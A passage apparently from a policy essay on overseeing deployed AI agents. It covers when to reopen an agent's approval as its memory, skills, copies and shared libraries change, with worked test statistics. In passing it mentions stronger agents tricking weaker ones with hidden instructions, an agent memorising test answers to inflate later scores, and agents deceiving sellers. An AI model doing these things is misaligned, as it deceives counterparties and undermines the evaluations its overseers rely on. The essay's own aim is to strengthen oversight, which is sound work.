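Recording the changes would be much easier than judging them. The slower steps in Binding Agent ID take 40 seconds of computing. If proving that an agent's memory had changed took as long, each agent would need just over three minutes of computing a day for these proofs.

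### Reopening approval when capability rises

A more selective rule would ignore most changes to memory and reopen approval when the agent became able to do something important that it couldn't do before. Counterparties could also use information about these new abilities. Chan and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be able to trick weaker ones with hidden instructions, so users might want their agents to deal only with agents that are no stronger. A certificate based on the bakery agent's abilities on its first day could mislead such a user by day 90.

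An examiner could test the agent at registration, with its memory and tools attached, and repeat the test every month. The rule might be:

reopen approval if current score − score at registration ≥ margin

The margin has to allow for chance differences between test scores. Suppose an agent passes half its tasks on average and each test has 100 tasks. Even if the agent hasn't changed, its second score has about a 9% chance of being at least 10 percentage points higher than its first. With a million agents, that would cause about 90,000 needless reviews a month. With 400 tasks per test, the chance falls to about 0.3%, or about 3,000 reviews. Longer tests cost more to run, but they would probably save money overall because reviews by people are much more expensive.

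An agent with memory might save the answers from one test and use them in the next, so the examiner should test a copy and delete it afterwards. This would also keep the test from affecting the agent that the bakery is using. The copy would contain the bakery's notes, so the provider might have to run the test itself and send only the result to the authority, under rules that let an auditor repeat some of the tests.

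The authority would do better to reopen approval when the agent passes tests for specific abilities, such as breaking into payment software or deceiving a seller, than when its overall score rises. The overall score could rise just because the agent had learned the names of local suppliers. But the authority would have to decide in advance which abilities matter, and it might overlook one.

Some methods of checking whether an agent has changed at all take less work. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving an agent a standard set of inputs and reducing its average behaviour to a hash, which the examiner can compare with an earlier one. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether an agent's installed identity holds when the model varies and the software stays fixed, and suggests asking the same questions before and after a real move. The bakery's provider could use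 either method after replacing the model. Both would show whether the agent behaved differently, but not whether it had become more dangerous, so they are better for choosing which agents to test than for deciding whether to withdraw approval.

Some changes, such as a first connection to a bank account, should reopen approval without any test because they are easy to see and plainly important. Making more than a certain number of copies could be another. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* points out that a new agent created from an existing configuration inherits what earlier agents learned. If the register treated 20 such copies as new agents, their entries might describe them as beginners when each already had months of experience. One test could cover all the copies until they had learned different things.

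Copying might be less common among agents that belong to an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues argue that a copy would have no money of its own, so the original would have to give it a share of the company's resources. This might discourage unnecessary copies, but an agent would still have reason to make 20 if they would earn more than they cost.

### Shared memories and skill libraries

All these methods assume that an authority can tell which memory and skills belong to which agent. Suppose the bakery's provider has 400 customers and keeps one library of skills for all their agents. An agent at a hotel works out how to get refunds from a stubborn supplier and saves the method to the library. The next morning the bakery's agent can use it too, although nobody at the bakery has changed anything.

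It is hard to say how many agents have changed. If the library belongs to each agent, one update has changed 400 agents and could trigger 400 reviews. If the library is separate from the agents, none of them has changed, even though all of them can do something new. Arbel and colleagues discuss John Locke's idea that mental states belong to the same thinker if they interact with one another in the right way and not with anyone else's. Applied to the library, this could make all 400 agents parts of a single agent with 400 owners, which would be of little use to a court. Zhao and Zhao also leave open how to merge the memories of copies that have learned different things.

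The problem is worse if another firm supplies the library. The bakery's owner may not know when that firm updates a skill, and the provider may know but have no right to inspect it. Requiring the owner to report every change would put the duty on the person with the least information, but the library's supplier may not know that a customer has combined the skill with a payment tool.

The best argument for keeping the agent as the unit of regulation is that the danger depends on how its parts combine. A skill for moving money does nothing in an agent with no access to an account, and a payment tool is less dangerous in an agent that doesn't know how to misuse it. Only a test of the agent with everything attached can show what the combination can do. A bank can also refuse an agent's credential, so an authority that found a dangerous combination could stop it without banning the model or closing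 a library that thousands of other businesses use safely.

However, an authority can't test "everything attached" if it can't determine where the agent ends. An owner could try to avoid a review by moving the agent's notes to an outside service and saying that the agent hadn't changed. Regulating the model avoids this dispute because a model's weights have a clear boundary. Regulating the company does too, because it makes no difference whether the company keeps a skill inside the agent or outside it.

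A law could address much of the problem by defining an agent by what it can access. Anything the agent can read from or act through while using its credential would count as part of it, whoever owned the files, so the owner would gain nothing by moving the notes elsewhere. A shared library would be part of many agents at once. This is philosophically awkward, but a register could handle it by having each agent's entry refer to the library's own entry.

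An update to the library would then need one initial review instead of 400. The reviewer could test the new skill with a few common combinations of models and tools, and only agents with unusual or risky tools, such as access to large bank accounts, would need their own tests. Reviewing each update wouldn't work for open websites, which agents can also read, because they change constantly. The definition would have to exclude them or cover only the pages the agent saves. The library's operator would have to announce each update before agents could load it. A bakery whose agent used an unregistered library would have to arrange its own tests.
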